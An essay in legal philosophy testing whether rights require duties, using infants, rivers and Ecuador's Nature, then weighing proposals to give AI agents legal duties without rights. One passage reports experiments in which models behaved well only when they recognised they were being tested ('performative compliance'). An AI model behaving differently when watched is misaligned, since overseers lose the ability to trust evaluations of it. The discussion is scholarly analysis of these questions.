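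Article 1 of that law grants the lagoon and its basin legal personality and recognizes them as a subject of rights. Article 2 gives them the right to exist and evolve naturally, and the right to protection, conservation and restoration. Three bodies, made up of officials, local people and scientists, together act as the lagoon's guardian. Anyone can also sue in the lagoon's name and can recover the costs of the case if they win.

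The law imposes many duties on public authorities, companies and individuals, but none on the lagoon. So lawmakers can make something a legal person without copying the New Zealand formula.

Calling the Mar Menor lagoon a legal person may still have some effect. Article 38 of the Spanish Civil Code lets legal persons own property, take on obligations and go to court, in accordance with the laws and rules that govern them. The Mar Menor law doesn't give the lagoon any property or authorise its guardians to borrow on its behalf, so the lagoon probably can't owe anyone money today. But it is a little like a newborn without property, because it is already a person and a later parliament could add a fund and a power to make contracts.

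Deputies from Vox, a right-wing party, challenged the law. In November 2024, the Spanish Constitutional Court upheld it by seven votes to five. The majority treated legal personality as a means of protecting the environment that parliament may choose, and did not require the lagoon to have duties in exchange.

| | Nature in Ecuador | Mar Menor | Whanganui River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law call it a legal person? | No | Yes | Yes |
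| Does the law give it duties? | No | No | Yes |
| Who can go to court for it? | Anyone | Anyone | Mainly Te Pou Tupua |
| What property does the law give it? | None | None | Part of its bed and a fund |

The second and fourth rows match, probably not by coincidence. A duty to pay is of little use against something that owns nothing. In Ecuador, even the copper under Los Cedros belongs to the State, because the constitution makes the State the owner of non-renewable resources. New Zealand gave its river property and had to decide what the river could owe as an owner, a question Ecuador and Spain avoided.

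### What is left of same-holder pairing

The correlativity of rights and duties still holds in these cases. The Constitutional Court held that Los Cedros had a right to exist and that a ministry had failed in its duty to respect that right. Cases such as the river under volcanic ash are doubtful because it is unclear whether anyone has the corresponding duty.

Ecuador's constitution is much harder to reconcile with same-holder pairing, the thesis that whoever holds rights also has duties. If Nature really holds the rights the constitution gives it, it is a counterexample, because the constitution gives it no duties. A defender of the thesis could reply that Nature may have duties through Ecuadorians, who have duties themselves. The constitution's preamble describes humans as part of Nature, and the Corte Constitucional del Ecuador called them an inseparable part of it in the Los Cedros judgment.

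I don't think this works, since a part can owe something that the whole does not. If a shareholder hasn't paid her rent, the company doesn't owe it to her landlord. The holder of the rights in court may also be smaller than all of Nature. The judges treated the Los Cedros forest itself as a rights holder, and the forest doesn't include the ministry in Quito that wronged it.

The New York judges' more careful version required only the *capacity* for duties, but Ecuador raises the same problem for this test as infants did. If an entity only has to be able to owe something, Nature may meet the test, since a legislature could give it a fund and a guardian. If the entity must be able to perform its duties itself, Nature does not meet the test, yet it has had constitutional rights in Ecuador since 2008.

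The New York judges also appealed to the social contract, but Kramm discusses a contract theory with the opposite result, adapted from the philosopher Andrew I. Cohen. People depend on Nature to survive, so each has a selfish reason to want the others to protect it. They can agree among themselves to owe duties to Nature and let anyone enforce those duties on its behalf. Nature isn't a party to the agreement, so it makes no promises. It is like the granddaughter in the example of the will, who gains a right from an arrangement between adults.

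Critics of this theory object that it makes Nature's status second-class, because the people who made the agreement can cancel it. The 2025 referendum makes that objection hard to dismiss. Kramm answers that people would still depend on Nature afterwards and so would have a reason to make a new agreement. That may be too optimistic about voters, but rights-holders with duties are vulnerable in the same way. A constituent assembly could also have rewritten the rights of Ecuadorians, who have duties such as paying taxes.

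## Whether infants and rivers really hold rights

Someone who believes that all rights holders must also have duties can answer these cases by denying that babies, rivers or Nature hold rights. A ban on poisoning the Whanganui River gives people duties, but they might owe those duties to the iwi, to the public or to nobody in particular. The river would then hold no rights, just as a cathedral holds none when the law protects it from demolition.

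Correlativity means that R(a, b, p) is true exactly when D(b, a, p) is. This doesn't settle whether infants and rivers hold rights, because it doesn't explain what makes b owe the duty to a rather than to somebody else. Philosophers have two main answers. According to *will theory*, b owes the duty to whoever controls it, meaning whoever can insist on it or release b from it. According to *interest theory*, b owes the duty to whoever has the interests it protects.

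Both theories say that a landlord has a right to her rent. They differ when one person controls a duty that benefits another. Suppose Tom pays a gardener to mow his elderly father's lawn. Will theorists say that Tom has the right, because only he can cancel the arrangement. Interest theorists can say that his father has one too, because the mowing benefits him.

Interest theorists can't give a right to everyone who benefits, though. Kurki (2018), in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, imagines Mary, who lives on social security and spends part of each payment at the only grocery store in the area. The grocer gains when the state pays Mary, but the state doesn't owe the grocer anything. Kurki's solution, which he adapts from the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, is to ask what someone would have to prove to show that the state had breached its duty. It is enough to prove that a payment was due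 and that Mary didn't get it. The grocer's lost sales add nothing to the proof, so he has no right. In general, X has a right that matches a duty if and only if:

1. X is the kind of thing that can hold rights, and
2. some set of facts that is just enough to prove a breach, with nothing superfluous in it, includes a fact that is typically bad for beings like X.

A baby easily meets the second condition. If someone hits her, part of proving that he breached his duty is showing that he hit her. Most of the disagreement about rivers concerns the first condition.

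### Babies as a test of will theory

A baby can't demand that anyone perform a duty or release anyone from one, so on the simplest version of will theory she has no rights. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart accepted this in 1955. He thought that talk of babies' rights made "an idle use" of the word, because it is enough to say that ill-treating them is wrong. The American philosopher Carl Wellman accepted it too, although Kurki notes that Wellman admitted to "a period of intellectual and emotional crisis" when he realised what his theory implied.

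The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick uses children as a test case for will theory in his 1976 paper *Children's Rights*, which appears in Nino's collection *Rights* (1992). He starts from the claim that every child has a right from birth to care, nurture and, if possible, love. Will theory can't accommodate this right, so he rejects the theory rather than the right.

Hart could object that this assumes what it is meant to prove. But MacCormick also argues that "children have a right to care" means something different from "people ought to care for children". If neglected children grow up to be a burden on taxpayers, that might show that we ought to care for children, but it would be an odd reason to say they have a right to care. Similarly, a farmer who wants fat turkeys for Christmas ought to feed them well, but nobody would conclude that the turkeys have a right to be fat for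 Christmas. For MacCormick, ascribing a right to a group presupposes that the treatment is normally good for each member, and so important that it would be wrong to withhold it from any of them. If he is correct, saying that babies have a right to care adds something to saying that we ought to care for them, because it specifies whose good the duty is for.

The standard reply from will theorists is that a guardian can exercise the control on the baby's behalf. Hart himself adopted a version of this reply in 1982. He gave two reasons why the power to enforce or waive a duty belongs to the child and not to the guardian. The first is that what the guardian may do with the power depends on what the child could do with it if she were an adult. The second is that when she grows up, she can use the power herself without anyone transferring it to her.

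This works well for the granddaughter's claim for the £10,000. Her guardian can sue the solicitor for her while she is a child, and she can sue him herself once she turns eighteen.

It works badly for the right to care. The person who acts for a baby is normally her parent, who also has the duty to look after her, and parents can't excuse themselves from feeding their children. MacCormick adds that nobody else should be able to excuse them either. A court that places a neglected child with foster parents is getting someone else to do what the original parents failed to do. It isn't releasing them from their duty, and it may still punish them. An official who finds that a child needs more care can't choose not to insist on it, as a landlord can with a late rent payment.

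A will theorist could answer that in practice some official decides whether to go to court. But the will theorist must then explain why the official is exercising the baby's right and not his own. The obvious reason is that he is supposed to protect her interests, but that explanation relies on the interest theory.

Hart's second reason also fails for a baby whose severe mental disability means she will never be able to take over from her guardian. If the theory dropped the requirement that she eventually take over, having a representative would be enough, but Kurki points out that animals would then qualify too. By 2005, 27 American states allowed people to set up trusts for their pets, with a human to enforce them. Kurki doesn't mind giving rights to pets, but he doubts that a theory with this result is still a will theory, because there is no will for the representative to represent.

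### Who is owed the £5,000?

Kurki's own test case is about compensation. Gilly wrongfully injures a baby, Sam, and has to pay £5,000. To whom does she owe it?

Interest theorists can say that Gilly wronged Sam and owes him the money. Will theorists who deny that babies have rights need another answer. Some of them, such as Hillel Steiner, hold that rights which seem to belong to children really belong to their representatives or to officials. Gilly would then owe the money to, for example, Sam's father. But the law doesn't treat it as the father's money. He can't use it to pay his own debts, and he has to spend it in Sam's interests. It is also strange to say that by hurting Sam, Gilly wronged his father and not him.

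Alternatively, will theorists could say that Gilly had a duty not to hurt Sam but owed it to nobody, though then it is hard to explain why she has to compensate anyone. Or they could say that she wronged Sam without violating any right of his. This is more plausible, but it requires a separate account of what wronging someone is, and given one, it isn't clear what we gain by refusing to call Sam's protection a right.

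This example concerns the law, so it is weaker evidence about moral rights. But same-holder pairing is treated here as a claim about law, and the law's treatment of babies is much easier to describe with interest theory.

### O'Neill on starting with obligations

One can accept that babies have rights and still think that their rights are the wrong place to start. MacCormick held that parents have a duty to care for their child *because* she has a right to care. If they die, her right remains, and someone else must fulfil it. He also used a Scottish statute of 1964 to argue that a right can exist before the duty does. When someone dies without a will, the children at once have a right to what is left of the estate after certain prior claims, although a court has yet to appoint the executor who will owe it to them. (A defender of correlativity could say that until then they only have a claim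 against whoever becomes executor.)

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued for starting with obligations instead of rights. We owe some obligations, such as not hitting people, to everyone. We owe others to particular people, as a teacher does to her pupils. In both cases we can say who has the matching right. But adults may also have an obligation to be kind to children and to help them even when it is inconvenient, and nobody can do that for every child. Until something connects an adult with a particular child, no child can claim that adult's help as a right.

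O'Neill calls these obligations imperfect, meaning that an adult may choose which children to help and how, but must help some. A man who has never harmed a child but has never helped one either, even when it would have taken him five minutes, may not have violated any child's rights. O'Neill can still say that he has failed in an obligation. We would probably miss this failure if we began with a list of children's rights.

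The disagreement matters most when nobody has the job of looking after a child. Suppose a baby's parents die in a country with no orphanages, fostering or social services. MacCormick would say that the baby still has a right to care and that people need to work out who should provide it. O'Neill would say that many people have an obligation to help such children, but that the baby's right to care is incomplete until some institution gives the task to someone. The strict definition of a claim-right favours O'Neill, since R(a, b, p) requires a duty-bearer, b. The same difficulty arises with Ecuador's river under volcanic ash.

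None of this gives much support to same-holder pairing, the idea that whoever has rights must also have duties. The orphan still has a right not to be injured, because everyone has a duty not to injure her. Once a foster parent takes her in, she also has a right to care, and she owes nothing in return.

### Kurki's case against rivers

Under will theory, a river has a weaker claim to rights than a baby, because it can't control anyone's duties and will never grow up to take over from its guardian. The reply that a guardian can act for the river works only if having a representative is enough by itself to hold rights. In Ecuador, where anyone can sue on Nature's behalf, will theory would seem to make the whole population the holders of Nature's rights.

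Supporters of rights for rivers therefore usually appeal to interests. *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature* (Williams, 2025) cites Stone, a law professor who proposed trust funds for rivers, as an early example. Stone said he could judge whether his lawn wanted water with more certainty than the Attorney General could judge whether the United States wanted to appeal a ruling. The comparison is harder to answer than it looks, because the United States has legal rights even though officials have to judge what it wants.

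With a river, it is less obvious what has the interest. Kramm notes that it is hard to say where an ecosystem begins and ends, and why something so interconnected and changeable should count as one thing. He adds that courts can tolerate some vagueness, and a statute can draw the boundary anyway. A deeper problem is whether anything that happens inside the boundary can be good or bad *for the river*.

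Kurki argued in 2022 that nothing can, and that a river therefore can't be a legal person, whatever a statute calls it. His argument can be set out like this:

1. To be a legal person, something must be able to hold claim-rights or to act in law for itself.
2. A river can't act in law for itself, because it has no beliefs or intentions.
3. Only something that others can wrong can hold claim-rights.
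4. Others can wrong something only if it has a stake in how things go for it.
5. Only sentient beings, and some groups made up of them, have such a stake.
6. A river is neither sentient nor a group of sentient beings.
7. So a river can't be a legal person.

The second premise is hard to dispute. A river can't foresee a flood or agree to a contract.

The fifth is the most controversial. Some philosophers think that a plant has interests although it feels nothing, since it grows towards the light and does badly in the dark. Kurki replies that if maintaining oneself were enough to have interests, flames and hurricanes would have them too. He also borrows Christine Korsgaard's distinction between what helps a thing to work and what is good from its own point of view. Petrol is good for a car only in the first sense, because a car has no point of view. Unlike a car, a plant doesn't exist for somebody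 else's purposes, but it has no point of view either. So if I neglect a plant that I promised to water, I may wrong the person I promised, but not the plant.

Newborn babies are sentient, so they meet Kurki's condition for holding rights. Adults who will never wake from a coma do not meet it, and neither do babies born without most of their brain. Kurki calls these cases exceedingly difficult and admits that one possible conclusion is that such people have no rights. Most readers will find that unacceptable. The New York judges avoided that conclusion by appealing to the human community. Kurki could also add an exception for humans, but he would then have to explain why sentience matters so much for everything else.

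### What Parliament can and can't decide

Kurki accepts that the Act declaring New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person is valid law and that people have to obey it, but he denies that calling the river a person makes it one. The obvious objection is that Parliament decides who is a legal person. But the law can treat something as true without making it true. In *Mostyn v. Fabrigas*, an English case about wrongful imprisonment, the court treated Minorca as part of London so that the victim could sue, although the island was still in the Mediterranean.

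He thinks the example of companies also gives little support to the idea that a river can hold rights. "The company" can mean a bundle of rights and duties, or the people who jointly hold them. If it means the bundle, Parliament can create another one and name it Te Awa Tupua, but that leaves open who holds it. If it means the people, companies show only that groups of humans can be legal persons.

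Kurki distinguishes two ways of using legal personhood to protect a river. In the direct model, the law declares the river itself to be a person, as New Zealand did. In the indirect model, the law creates a separate legal person to look after the river. In the Australian state of Victoria, for example, the Victorian Environmental Water Holder manages water rights for the benefit of the state's rivers and wetlands. Kurki thinks the direct model is really the indirect one under another description, because New Zealand created something like a foundation or a trust, with property, a purpose and people who must carry it out.

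He leaves open whether such an arrangement has a beneficiary. A foundation, for example, may have a purpose but no beneficiary. For the Whanganui, he has suggested that the administrators owe their duties to all the sentient beings that depend on the river, taken together. Those beings would include the iwi and presumably the dogs and cattle that drink from it.

He also allows that the fiction may be worth having, because names matter in law. A country could give same-sex couples "civil partnerships" with exactly the rights of marriage, and the different name could still be an insult. Calling the river a person shows respect for the Māori view of it and may also make officials take its protection more seriously. But he thinks one can respect a view of the world without adopting it. Someone from the Whanganui iwi might reasonably answer that this is not much respect.

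Dziedzic (2025), in *Legal Personhood and Agency in the Age of the Rights of Nature*, objects that Kurki's exclusion of rivers depends on value judgements about claim-rights, although Kurki presents it as following from the concept of a legal person. Dziedzic thinks that a legislature can make anything a legal person, and that values matter only when we ask what it *should* choose. He is right that the third, fourth and fifth premises are not neutral descriptions of the law. Kurki more or less admits this for interest theory when he says that, on many versions of it, only things of ultimate value can hold rights, so deciding what can hold them involves a value judgement. But if a legislature can make anything a rights-holder by declaring it one, then the fact that Nature has rights and no duties in Ecuador shows only what Ecuador's constitution says. That would still refute same-holder pairing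 as a claim about what laws can contain, but it would not show whether anyone can wrong a river.

### Williams's reply

Williams tries to show that a river can hold rights even if it feels nothing. He argues against what he calls the no interest argument: holders of rights must have interests, interests require welfare, welfare requires sentience, and rivers aren't sentient.

He considers two simpler replies and sees problems with both. The first is that rivers are sentient, or something like it, which would require most Western philosophers and officials to change their view of what the world is made of. The second is that anything that pursues goals has interests. But an ecosystem's stability may be only a by-product of what its plants and animals do, and ecologists now doubt that ecosystems keep themselves stable at all. If pursuing goals were enough, cars, radiators and machine-learning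 algorithms might also qualify for rights.

So he attacks the first premise instead, using a distinction from the philosopher Rowan Cruft. When we say that X has a right because X's interest is important enough to give others a duty, we could mean either of two things:

- *The radical reading*: X's interest is important enough by itself.
- *The permissive reading*: X's interest is important enough by itself or because protecting it benefits others.

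On the radical reading, rivers have no rights, but companies, universities and states seem to lose theirs too. On the permissive reading, all of them keep their rights. A journalist, for example, has a right to protect her sources. Her own professional interest wouldn't justify such strong protection, but the public's interest in a free press helps justify it, and we still owe the duty to her. Williams concludes that we could likewise owe a river a duty not to pollute it, even if the interests of people and animals that need clean water partly justify that duty.

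The step from the journalist to the river is a weak point. The journalist has an interest of her own, and the public's interest only makes it weightier. Williams's permissive reading still refers to the interests of the rights-holder, and he concedes that it is difficult to argue that a river has any welfare. If it has none, it has no interest of its own for the public's interest to strengthen. He could use "interest" more broadly, as Kramer does, so that anything that can be improved or damaged has interests. But that definition again includes cars, and Kramer himself adds that a rights-holder must also have a certain moral status, of which sentience is a main sign.

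The other half of the dilemma is also less uncomfortable than Williams suggests. Kurki can still say that companies and universities hold rights because, unlike rivers, they consist of people. Williams expects a reply of this kind and says that it would make the no interest argument less simple and take away much of its intuitive force. That may be so, but a more complicated argument can still be correct.

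Williams argues that institutions can decide whether the duty is owed to the river or to those who benefit. He distinguishes duties that are *naturally directed*, like the duty not to torture Joe, which we would owe to Joe even if no law recognised it, from duties that are *institutionally directed*, which we owe to someone only because a law or custom says so. He accepts that duties to rivers are institutionally directed, but they may still be important. A parent's right to child support is partly institutional too, because the money is for the child but the law makes it payable to the parent. We could also have a natural duty to protect rivers that we owe to nobody in particular until a law directs it to the river. Here he draws on O'Neill, who thinks that duties to provide things like health care remain vague until institutions assign them.

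The comparison with O'Neill also shows how much Williams has conceded. A baby could already be wronged before a court assigned it a foster parent, whereas a river is owed a duty only because a statute directs one to it. A legislature could do the same for a cathedral, since many people benefit when its roof is repaired. Williams could accept that cathedrals have rights, but then having a right would no longer imply much about the thing that has it.

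Naming a river as a rights-holder would still have legal effects. Suppose a factory offers to pay every fisher, farmer and household along a river to put up with its waste, and they all accept. They can release the factory from its duty if it owes that duty only to them, but not if it owes it to the river. This is probably the best practical argument for naming the river as the rights-holder. But a foundation set up to keep the river clean could also refuse the money, and nobody would need to believe that the river itself had been wronged.

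### What is left under each theory

| | Does a newborn baby hold rights? | Does a river? |
|---|---|---|
| Will theory, if the holder must have control in person | No | No |
| Will theory, if a guardian can exercise control until the holder takes over | Yes for property, but doubtful for parental care | No |
| Interest theory, if holders must be sentient or consist of sentient beings | Yes | No |
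| Interest theory, on Williams's permissive reading | Yes | Yes, if a law directs duties to it |

Infants are a stronger example than rivers. They have rights under both versions of interest theory, which also matches courts' treatment of infants more closely than will theory does. A week-old girl with no property is therefore still a counterexample to the claim that everyone with rights has duties at the same time.

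The river counts against that claim only if something like Williams's view is correct. If Kurki is right, the rights of Nature in Ecuador and of the Whanganui River are ways of organising human duties: who must protect the river, who can take them to court and what the money is for. The river's own duties are then human duties too. When Te Awa Tupua owes compensation, it is the administrators, not the river, who must pay it out of a fund.

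Same-holder pairing would fail even under the strictest will theory. That theory denies that babies and rivers have rights, so neither would be a case of rights without duties. But babies can still owe tax. A baby whose shares pay large dividends would then have a duty to the state and no rights, not even a right to the dividends.

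## Whether duties can be separated from rights as rights are from duties

Most lawyers would give up will theory if it meant that a baby could have duties and no rights. But in *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose duties without rights for AI agents, and rely partly on the examples of children and rivers to show that this is possible.

### The legal actor proposal

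*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) considers AI agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer, including committing fraud or breaking into a hospital's network. An agent that did so today would not itself break the law, because the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe compares telling an AI system to follow the law to telling a cow to follow it.

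Their solution is a new category, the *legal actor*. Something is a legal actor if the law attributes some actions to it and imposes duties on it. A judge could then decide whether an AI agent itself had breached a duty, even if it had no rights. Developers and users would keep their own responsibilities, including a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law.

It would be simpler to say that an AI agent "breaks the law" whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe prefers actual duties, mainly because agents may do things that no human can, such as handing a task to copies of themselves, and jurors would struggle to imagine a human doing that. He also points out that employers are vicariously liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a tort, and something without duties can't commit one. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would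 avoid the problem by attributing an AI system's conduct to humans without giving the system any legal status.

The proposal is less radical than it sounds, because O'Keefe and his co-authors define a legal person as something with both rights and duties. On the wider definition, which requires only rights or duties, a legal actor is already a legal person. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), the lawyer Adrian McCullagh objects that AI systems can't bear responsibility in their own right because they lack legal personality. O'Keefe agrees that this is the law today. But a legislature that imposed duties on AI agents would give them legal personality in the wider sense, so McCullagh's argument doesn't show that a legislature couldn't impose such duties.

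### The inference from children and rivers

The argument of O'Keefe and colleagues can be set out like this:

1. The law protects children, comatose people, rivers and some other entities, but imposes fewer duties on them than on competent adults, or none.
2. So rights and duties are severable.
3. So something could have duties without having rights.
4. The law can impose duties on anything that can reason about the law and change its behaviour accordingly.
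5. AI agents can do this, at least to some degree.
6. So the law can impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

The third step doesn't follow from the first. For example, some mothers aren't grandmothers, but a woman can't be a grandmother without being a mother (leaving stepfamilies aside).

Duties might depend on rights even if rights don't depend on duties. In that case, nothing could have a duty without also having some right, but babies and Ecuador's Nature could still have exactly the legal status they have now. Examples of rights without duties therefore can't show that duties can exist without rights.

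In a footnote to *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and his co-authors say they know of nothing since the abolition of slavery that has had legal duties but no rights. They presume this is because humans, who ought to have rights, are the only natural beings that can respond to legal reasoning. This could count as evidence that duties depend on rights, but it doesn't show that they do. Until recently, anything that could read a statute could also feel pain and lose its home. If humans have duties because they can read statutes and rights because they can be harmed in these ways, duties and rights would have occurred together without either depending on the other.

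The first premise is also weaker than the argument needs. O'Keefe and his co-authors write that the law imposes "fewer duties" on these entities, which is accurate, since babies can owe tax. For environmental features, they cite an article about the Whanganui River, which has duties and liabilities by statute. Ecuador's Nature or a newborn without property would have been a better example. Reversing "full protection and few duties" gives an agent with many duties and few rights, rather than one with no rights.

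A simpler example than children or rivers shows that duties without rights are coherent. If a statute forbids an insurer's AI agent to disclose Nadia's medical records, the matching right belongs to Nadia, and correlativity gives the agent no right of its own.

### Interests and abilities

A better argument would explain *why* something can have rights without duties, or duties without rights, and *Law-Following AI* contains most of that argument. It says that the law protects children and rivers because something about them seems worth protecting, although they have little or no ability to reason about other people's rights and adjust their behaviour accordingly. It also says that the law can impose duties on anything whose behaviour responds to legal reasoning. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine a knife that can tell when someone is about to use it for murder and can retract its own blade.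 It would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

Together, these remarks suggest that rights depend on having interests that deserve protection, and duties on being able to understand and obey rules. This repairs the argument, because if rights and duties have different grounds, we can expect to find either without the other, unless having one ground requires having the other. Being a grandmother requires being a mother, but being able to follow rules doesn't obviously require having interests.

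The ability to understand rules explains who can bear a duty only when the bearer must perform it in person, as with the duty not to ride a scooter into people. A baby can owe tax without understanding rules because a guardian can deal with it.

| | Can understand and obey legal rules | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Has interests that deserve protection | Adults; AI agents (contested) | Infants; rivers (contested) |
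| Has no such interests | AI agents (contested) | Rivers (contested) |

Adults and infants are easy to classify. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction between legal personhood, which newborns have, and legal agency, the ability to change rights and duties by acting, which newborns may lack. Rivers appear in both rows because philosophers disagree about whether anything can be good or bad for a river.

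AI agents appear in both rows because it is unclear whether they have interests of their own. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that current artificial neural networks are probably not conscious, given their architecture, and that even if they were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave the question open and cite the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long for the view that some AI systems in the near future may matter morally for their own sake.

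Whether AI agents can have duties is also disputed. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could treat them as legal actors, but doubts that developers can make them reliably law-abiding. In some experiments, models behaved well when they recognised that they were being tested, without having adopted the goal that the test was supposed to measure. Hernandez Delgado calls this danger "performative compliance". It is a serious problem for anyone relying on law-following AI, but it doesn't show that AI agents can't have duties, because a thief who behaves only when the police are nearby can still understand the law against theft and has a duty to obey it.

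### An agent with something to lose

On this explanation, duties without rights are appropriate only in the bottom-left cell. If nothing can be good or bad for the insurer's agent, a law requiring people to treat it well would protect nobody, and a legislature could decline to pass one without wronging anyone.

A legislature could still give duties and no rights to an agent whose interests deserve protection, and judges could apply the statute without contradicting themselves. But the explanation would no longer justify the arrangement. The agent would be in the same category as human adults, and its closest precedent would be enslaved people. O'Keefe and his co-authors mention slavery as the historical case of duties without rights but reject it as a model.

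So a lot depends on whether the bottom-left cell can contain anything. One reason for doubt comes from O'Keefe and his co-authors' reply to a different objection. Many laws require a mental state, such as an intention to deceive, and critics say that AI systems have none. They reply that an intention may largely consist of a plan or disposition to do what furthers some goal and avoid what would frustrate it. An AI agent could have such a plan or disposition even if it feels nothing.

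This makes it easier to say that an agent intended a fraud, but it may make it harder to deny that the agent has interests. Some philosophers think that anything that pursues goals has an interest in achieving them. If they are right, every agent that can intend a fraud has interests, and duties would bring interests with them after all. Someone who holds this view could reply that not every interest deserves protection, since it's hard to believe that a chess program's interest in winning does. Those who think that interests require sentience can reply more simply that an agent that can't feel anything has no interests, even if it has goals. A defender of the legal actor proposal therefore needs one of these answers, and can't get it from the law about children.

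### Rights for other people's benefit

The other half of the explanation, that rights follow interests, is also too simple. O'Keefe and his co-authors include an entity's usefulness to other people among the things the law may want to protect. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes inherent reasons for giving something legal personality from instrumental ones, and instrumental reasons could apply to an AI agent that has no interests.

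Salib and Goldstein (2026) offer a reason of this kind. They want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue, for the sake of human safety. They argue that current law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Trade would give both sides something to lose from a conflict. *Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) also separates rights for AI from sentience. One of its arguments is that such rights could counterbalance the power of the companies that control AI systems.

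These are arguments that giving AI agents rights would be *useful*. If they succeed, humans would have a good reason to give rights even to an agent in the bottom-left cell. But a legislature that refused would be making a policy mistake, not wronging the agent. Such an agent could still have duties without rights, though perhaps it would be unwise to arrange things that way.

### A lawyer for the accused agent

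A more practical objection is that courts can't enforce duties without also recognising some rights. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars raised this objection at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. To decide fairly whether an AI agent has breached a duty, a court might have to let it have a lawyer, appeal, and rely on rights that could give it a defence. The *Proceedings* says "this seems correct", but adds that AI agents could still have many fewer rights than most legal persons.

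That is a much weaker claim than that an entity can have duties with no rights at all. It is also the conclusion that the premise about children supported, since the reverse of an entity with few duties is an entity with few rights.

The retreat may go further than necessary. Suppose the law normally forbids an AI agent to enter a building's control system, but makes an exception for putting out a fire. An agent that relies on the exception needs only what Hohfeld called a privilege, so nobody has to owe it anything.

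A right to a lawyer is different, because someone has to provide the lawyer. But the company that runs the agent could hold this right. If the company will have to pay for a breach, it has a reason to contest a weak accusation. It may not do so when it would rather blame the agent, for example because its own managers gave the illegal order. Someone should then test the evidence from the agent's side, if only because the managers might otherwise escape liability. A court could appoint a lawyer to do that for the public's benefit. So a fair trial gives the agent a right of its own only if a wrong verdict would be unfair *to the agent*, which depends on whether the agent has interests.

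### Funds, ships and estates that owe things

Hernandez Delgado looked in existing law for entities that can owe something even though the law doesn't call them persons, and there are quite a few. In the United States, a bankruptcy estate has its own assets and can sue and be sued. An English partnership can go to court in its firm's name. A claimant in a shipping dispute can sue the ship.

Hernandez Delgado thinks that a good model for AI agents should have five features:

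- its own tax number
- assets that are kept separate
- the ability to take part in a court case in its own name
- no automatic personal liability for the people connected with it
- a supervisor that has to authorise it in advance

Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* ("entities without legal personality") and Britain's authorised unit trusts do best on this test. The Spanish category includes investment funds, pension funds and associations of flat owners. An authorised unit trust is an investment fund that needs approval from the Financial Conduct Authority.

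Spain could add AI agents to its category. Each would have a tax number, a developer or administrator as its legal representative, and a separate pool of money, perhaps one set aside for computing power. If a travel company's agent illegally overcharged customers by 30,000 euros, the customers would claim the money from the pool, not the developer's other assets. A regulator would check that each agent followed the law before anyone could use it, and might check again after substantial retraining. The regulator could also withdraw an agent's licence to use computing power.

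This is a useful sketch of how an AI agent could be fined. But the Spanish funds are weak evidence that duties without rights already exist, because they hold assets and take part in court cases. They seem to have both rights and duties, and to lack only the title of legal person. The unit trust comes closer to having no rights, since a trustee holds its assets for the investors. But Hernandez Delgado says claimants sue it through its manager or trustee, so it's hard to say what the trust owes that the manager or trustee doesn't owe in their official role.

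A court can sell a ship to pay a claim, although nobody thinks that ships have rights. This makes the ship look like the purest example of duties without rights, but O'Keefe and his co-authors could hardly use it, because they write that lawsuits against things are really about the legal relations between humans and the thing.

Hernandez Delgado also asks why an agent would comply if it gained nothing, and describes a draft proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil. Suppose a publisher wants an AI agent to translate a book. The publisher contracts with a trusted human, promising a benefit if the translation is good enough. The human promises to pass the benefit on to the agent in whatever form it asks for, but the agent can't enforce this promise.

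Hernandez Delgado compares Weil's agent to the investors in a unit trust, on the ground that neither has legal personality. But the investors are ordinary people and companies, so they do have legal personality and can go to court if a trustee keeps their money. Weil's agent would have to rely on the human's honesty. An agent that wants payment for its work is also a doubtful example of something with no interests.

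### Who acts for an idol, and who acts for an agent

All the entities on Hernandez Delgado's list act through people. This is central to a 2026 paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center. In the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she argues that nonhuman legal persons have worked through human office-holders for two thousand years. Her examples include the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), the Hindu idol, the *waqf* (an Islamic endowment) and the river. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace these office-holders. AI agents reverse the arrangement, since they act in practice without legal status, sometimes with no identifiable human in the responsible role.

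The contrast is clearer if we separate who owes a duty, who performs it and who pays for a breach. The Whanganui River relies on Te Pou Tupua to perform its duties, and office-holders who neglect them can be replaced. An AI agent that is a legal actor owes its duties and performs them itself, but somebody else has to pay for a breach because the agent owns nothing. If the agent performs badly, there is no separate office-holder to dismiss.

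The office may even make it possible to treat a river as a person. Oza (2026) argues in *Personification in Private Law* that we can personify rivers and idols because private law assigns the exercise of legal powers in a way that creates a new place where decisions are made. An AI agent already makes decisions, but it may lack a human who answers for them.

How much this matters depends on who built and deployed the agent. Rajagopalan distinguishes three situations:

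1. One company builds the agent and deploys it.
2. The developer and the deployer are different, but both are known.
3. Nobody can identify a developer or a deployer.

She tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability in each situation. All five doctrines fail in the third situation because there is nobody to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't help by itself, since it would still have no representative or assets, and there would still be no mechanism for stopping it.

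The third situation could arise quite easily. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) mentions a creator who dies, disappears or is in a country like North Korea, and a chain of agents so long that nobody can trace the last one to the person who started the first.

Rajagopalan objects to legal personhood, which O'Keefe and his co-authors don't ask for, but most of her objection also applies to duties alone. Under the legal actor proposal, a victim in her first two situations could still sue a human. In the third, the victim could prove that the agent had breached its duty and still have nobody to collect from. The duty might help prevent the harm if the vanished developer had designed the agent to refuse illegal orders, but it would be little use if someone had designed the agent to accept them.

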